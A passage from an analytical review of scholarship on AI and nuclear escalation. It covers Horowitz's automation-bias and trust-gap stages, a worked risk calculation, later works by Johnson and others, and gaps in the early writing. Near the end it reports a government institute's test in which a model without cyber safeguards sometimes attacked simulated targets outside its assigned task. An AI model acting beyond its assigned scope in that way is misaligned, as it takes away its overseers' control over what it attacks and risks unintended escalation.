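1. In the automation bias period, enthusiasm runs ahead of the technology. Officers may trust an unreliable warning program, or leaders may take chances in a crisis because they overrate their surveillance.
2. In the trust gap period, disappointment or accidents have lowered expectations while the technology has kept improving. The danger is now that officers ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm.
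3. In the calibrated period, experience has brought expectations and performance together.

Horowitz illustrates a trust gap with the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles had matured. He compares the first stage to the "hype cycle" of the research firm Gartner, in which inflated expectations collapse before a technology settles into useful work. He admits that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through one.

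Geist and Lohn's workshop participants also thought the early period was the riskiest, but Horowitz adds the danger of trusting too little and a reason for the change. His stages have no dates, however, and he allows that accidents can push a technology backwards and that individuals can be further along than their organisations. An observer could therefore put a reckless government in the first stage and a hesitant one in the second after the event. Comparing officers' trust in a program with its measured accuracy would fix this. If they believe it is right 99 per cent of the time and tests show 95 per cent, they are in the first stage, whatever their government does.

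A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows why Horowitz expects confidence in second-strike forces to govern how much risk a state takes with AI. Suppose that a government puts the chance of an attack at p each year, and that automation would rescue its ability to retaliate in a share g of attacks. If it thinks a mistaken launch as bad as a failure to retaliate, it will automate when it believes that the yearly chance of a mistaken launch is below

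p × g.

Suppose p is 1 per cent. A state with secure forces gains little from automation, so its g might be 2 per cent and its limit 0.02 per cent a year. For a state that expects to lose its leaders and launchers at once, g might be 60 per cent and the limit 0.6 per cent a year, 30 times higher. The table combines these limits with the three stages.

| Stage | Real yearly risk of a mistaken launch | Risk the government believes in | State with secure forces | State with insecure forces |
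|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 2% | 0.3% | Refuses | Adopts, a mistake by its own standard |
| Trust gap | 0.1% | 1% | Refuses | Refuses, a mistake by its own standard |
| Calibration | 0.1% | 0.1% | Refuses | Adopts |

With these numbers the secure state refuses at every stage, so confidence in its forces matters more than trust in the technology, as Horowitz says. In the last row, the insecure state now judges the system correctly and still accepts a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which adds up to nearly 5 per cent over 50 years. Its neighbours and rivals would suffer from a mistaken launch without having agreed to the risk, so better knowledge of AI does not make a frightened government's choice safe for others.

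The claim is hard to test because outsiders cannot see how confident a government is that it could retaliate. If they infer fear from the decision to automate, nothing could disprove the claim. They would need a separate measure of confidence, such as the number of missile submarines at sea or the share of launchers that leave their garrisons. Horowitz's own example also fits the claim imperfectly, because he links Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers to Russia's conventional weakness against the United States rather than to doubt about retaliation. He suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might find automation more tempting, and treats this as a question for future evidence to settle.

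Paul Scharre, who wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?* with Horowitz and Alexander Velez-Green, has also revisited the subject. In 2024 he and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. When War on the Rocks asked them two years later what had changed, they answered in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp 2026) that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from cyberattack.

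Johnson wrote in 2020 that the most pressing risk to nuclear security was the premature use of unreliable AI with nuclear weapons. Six years later, Scharre and Depp's assessment that such uses are a low priority for the Pentagon counts against that claim. It is consistent with Horowitz's 2019 view that conventional uses might be the larger risk, since the Pentagon has put its effort there. But where the Pentagon uses AI is weak evidence of how dangerous those uses are. Its priorities can also change quickly, and the assessment does not apply to Russia or North Korea.

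Horowitz also cites two later works on the subject. Edward Geist followed the RAND paper with a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, whose title refers to the condition that he and Lohn had worried about. Herbert Lin's 2025 essay in the *Texas National Security Review* proposes a "commonsense approach" to the costs and benefits of AI in nuclear weapons. In considering benefits as well as costs, it is closer to the RAND paper than to Johnson's early articles.

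The proposed remedies have also become more modest. Altmann and Sauer asked for a ban, while Horowitz suggests an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement. Rivals would share information about their autonomous systems so that an accident is not mistaken for an attack. He expects it to work best in peacetime, because outsiders cannot see how much a machine is deciding for itself. Sixty countries have endorsed a looser American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI.

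### Have newer articles added evidence?

Newer work has added evidence on narrow questions. Researchers have estimated the cost of radar satellites and the distance at which sonar can detect a submarine, tested how 9,000 people take advice from software, and, as Kenneth Payne did in 2026, run language models through simulated crises. Most of the newer articles on whether AI makes leaders more likely to use nuclear weapons, however, develop theory.

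Johnson's later article on inadvertent escalation, published in the *European Journal of International Security* in August 2022, starts from Herman Kahn's picture of escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs. Johnson argues that AI is creating new rungs and shortcuts up and down the ladder, and could cause rivals to misjudge each other's position on it. This is a useful way to describe confusion in a crisis, but it is a weak prediction because a shortcut can lead in either direction.

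Four years later, *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (Johnson, 2026) applied the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between "foxes", who are flexible and think in probabilities, and "hedgehogs", who stick to a doctrine. Johnson suggests that the two would trust, question or override the same machine advice in different ways, with consequences for deterrence. The argument is conceptual, but a researcher could test it by grouping officers according to cognitive style, giving them identical machine advice, some of it wrong, and comparing how often each group followed it.

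In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) took a blunter view of the writing on AI and strategy. He quoted ChatGPT's list of military uses of AI, which ran from autonomous weapons to predictive maintenance, and remarked that it reflected "a large speculative literature", both hopeful and gloomy. A program trained on such writing can repeat its claims whether or not they are true, so the list shows only how common they have become.

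Journals also make up a smaller part of the discussion than their early role suggests. Horowitz opens his 2026 article by citing 12 works from 2018 to 2025 on AI and strategic stability. Three appeared in journals, one is Geist's book, and the other eight are reports or preprints, mostly from think tanks. Such work can still be good, but anonymous referees review less of it before it circulates.

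### What the early articles missed

Language models barely appear in the early articles. Johnson's delegation article mentions Google Translate and Google Assistant as examples of narrow AI, and Geist and Lohn cite programs that answer simple emails as a reason people might come to trust machines too much.

General language models change the argument that a lack of real data on nuclear war would hold back an AI adviser. These models learn from general text, so they can give fluent advice on a nuclear crisis without such data. The advice has no better basis than before, but it is much easier to get, because a staff officer can ask for it without the government deciding to build an adviser. This makes Johnson's worry about gradual, unplanned delegation more plausible than it was when he wrote.

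Language models also weaken the Complacents' reassurance that interpreting a nuclear crisis would take general human intelligence. Good judgement may require it, but a machine without good judgement can still influence a decision if its answers sound reasonable to a tired person with little time.

The early articles also treated states as the makers and owners of military AI. Geist and Lohn foresaw that private investment would drive progress, but none of the six works discussed at length what would happen if armed forces rented their most capable software from companies that also sold it to the public. By 2026 the American military was using commercial language models this way, reportedly including in the war in Iran.

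A company can update, restrict or withdraw a model for its own reasons, and each update may change how the model behaves. If the supplier replaced a warning program every six months, no version would last long enough to complete the years of trials needed to prove its false-alarm rate. A government could freeze one version, but that version would become more outdated each year.

The largest gap in the early articles is AI agents that carry out cyber operations. The articles often discuss hacking, but usually with people as the hackers and AI as the victim or the assistant. Johnson listed machine learning that finds weaknesses in networks among the military uses of AI, and recalled that malware had infected American drones in 2011. The articles hardly mention programs that plan and complete an intrusion by themselves, perhaps against a target that nobody chose. According to The Next Web, the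 British government's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that an early version of an OpenAI model, tested without its cyber safeguards, sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task.

The targets were simulated, so the result shows an ability, not a break-in at any real command network. But that ability fits badly into the categories strategists use. In his 2022 article, Johnson divided unintentional escalation into inadvertent, accidental and catalytic. In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two rivals against each other. An agent that strays from a conventional military network into a nuclear one could look to the victim like any of these, or like a deliberate attack. In his argument about shared command systems, James Acton assumes that an officer chose the target and could have known its nuclear role. With an agent there may be no such officer, and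 the government could then truthfully deny ordering the intrusion but could not prove it.

Even recent work tends to leave out AI agents. Horowitz's 2026 article covers algorithms for specific tasks and explicitly sets aside AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own methods. This keeps the argument manageable, as setting aside superintelligence did for Geist and Lohn. Agents fall between task-specific algorithms and superintelligence, because they can pursue a broad goal through steps that nobody specified and still make basic mistakes.
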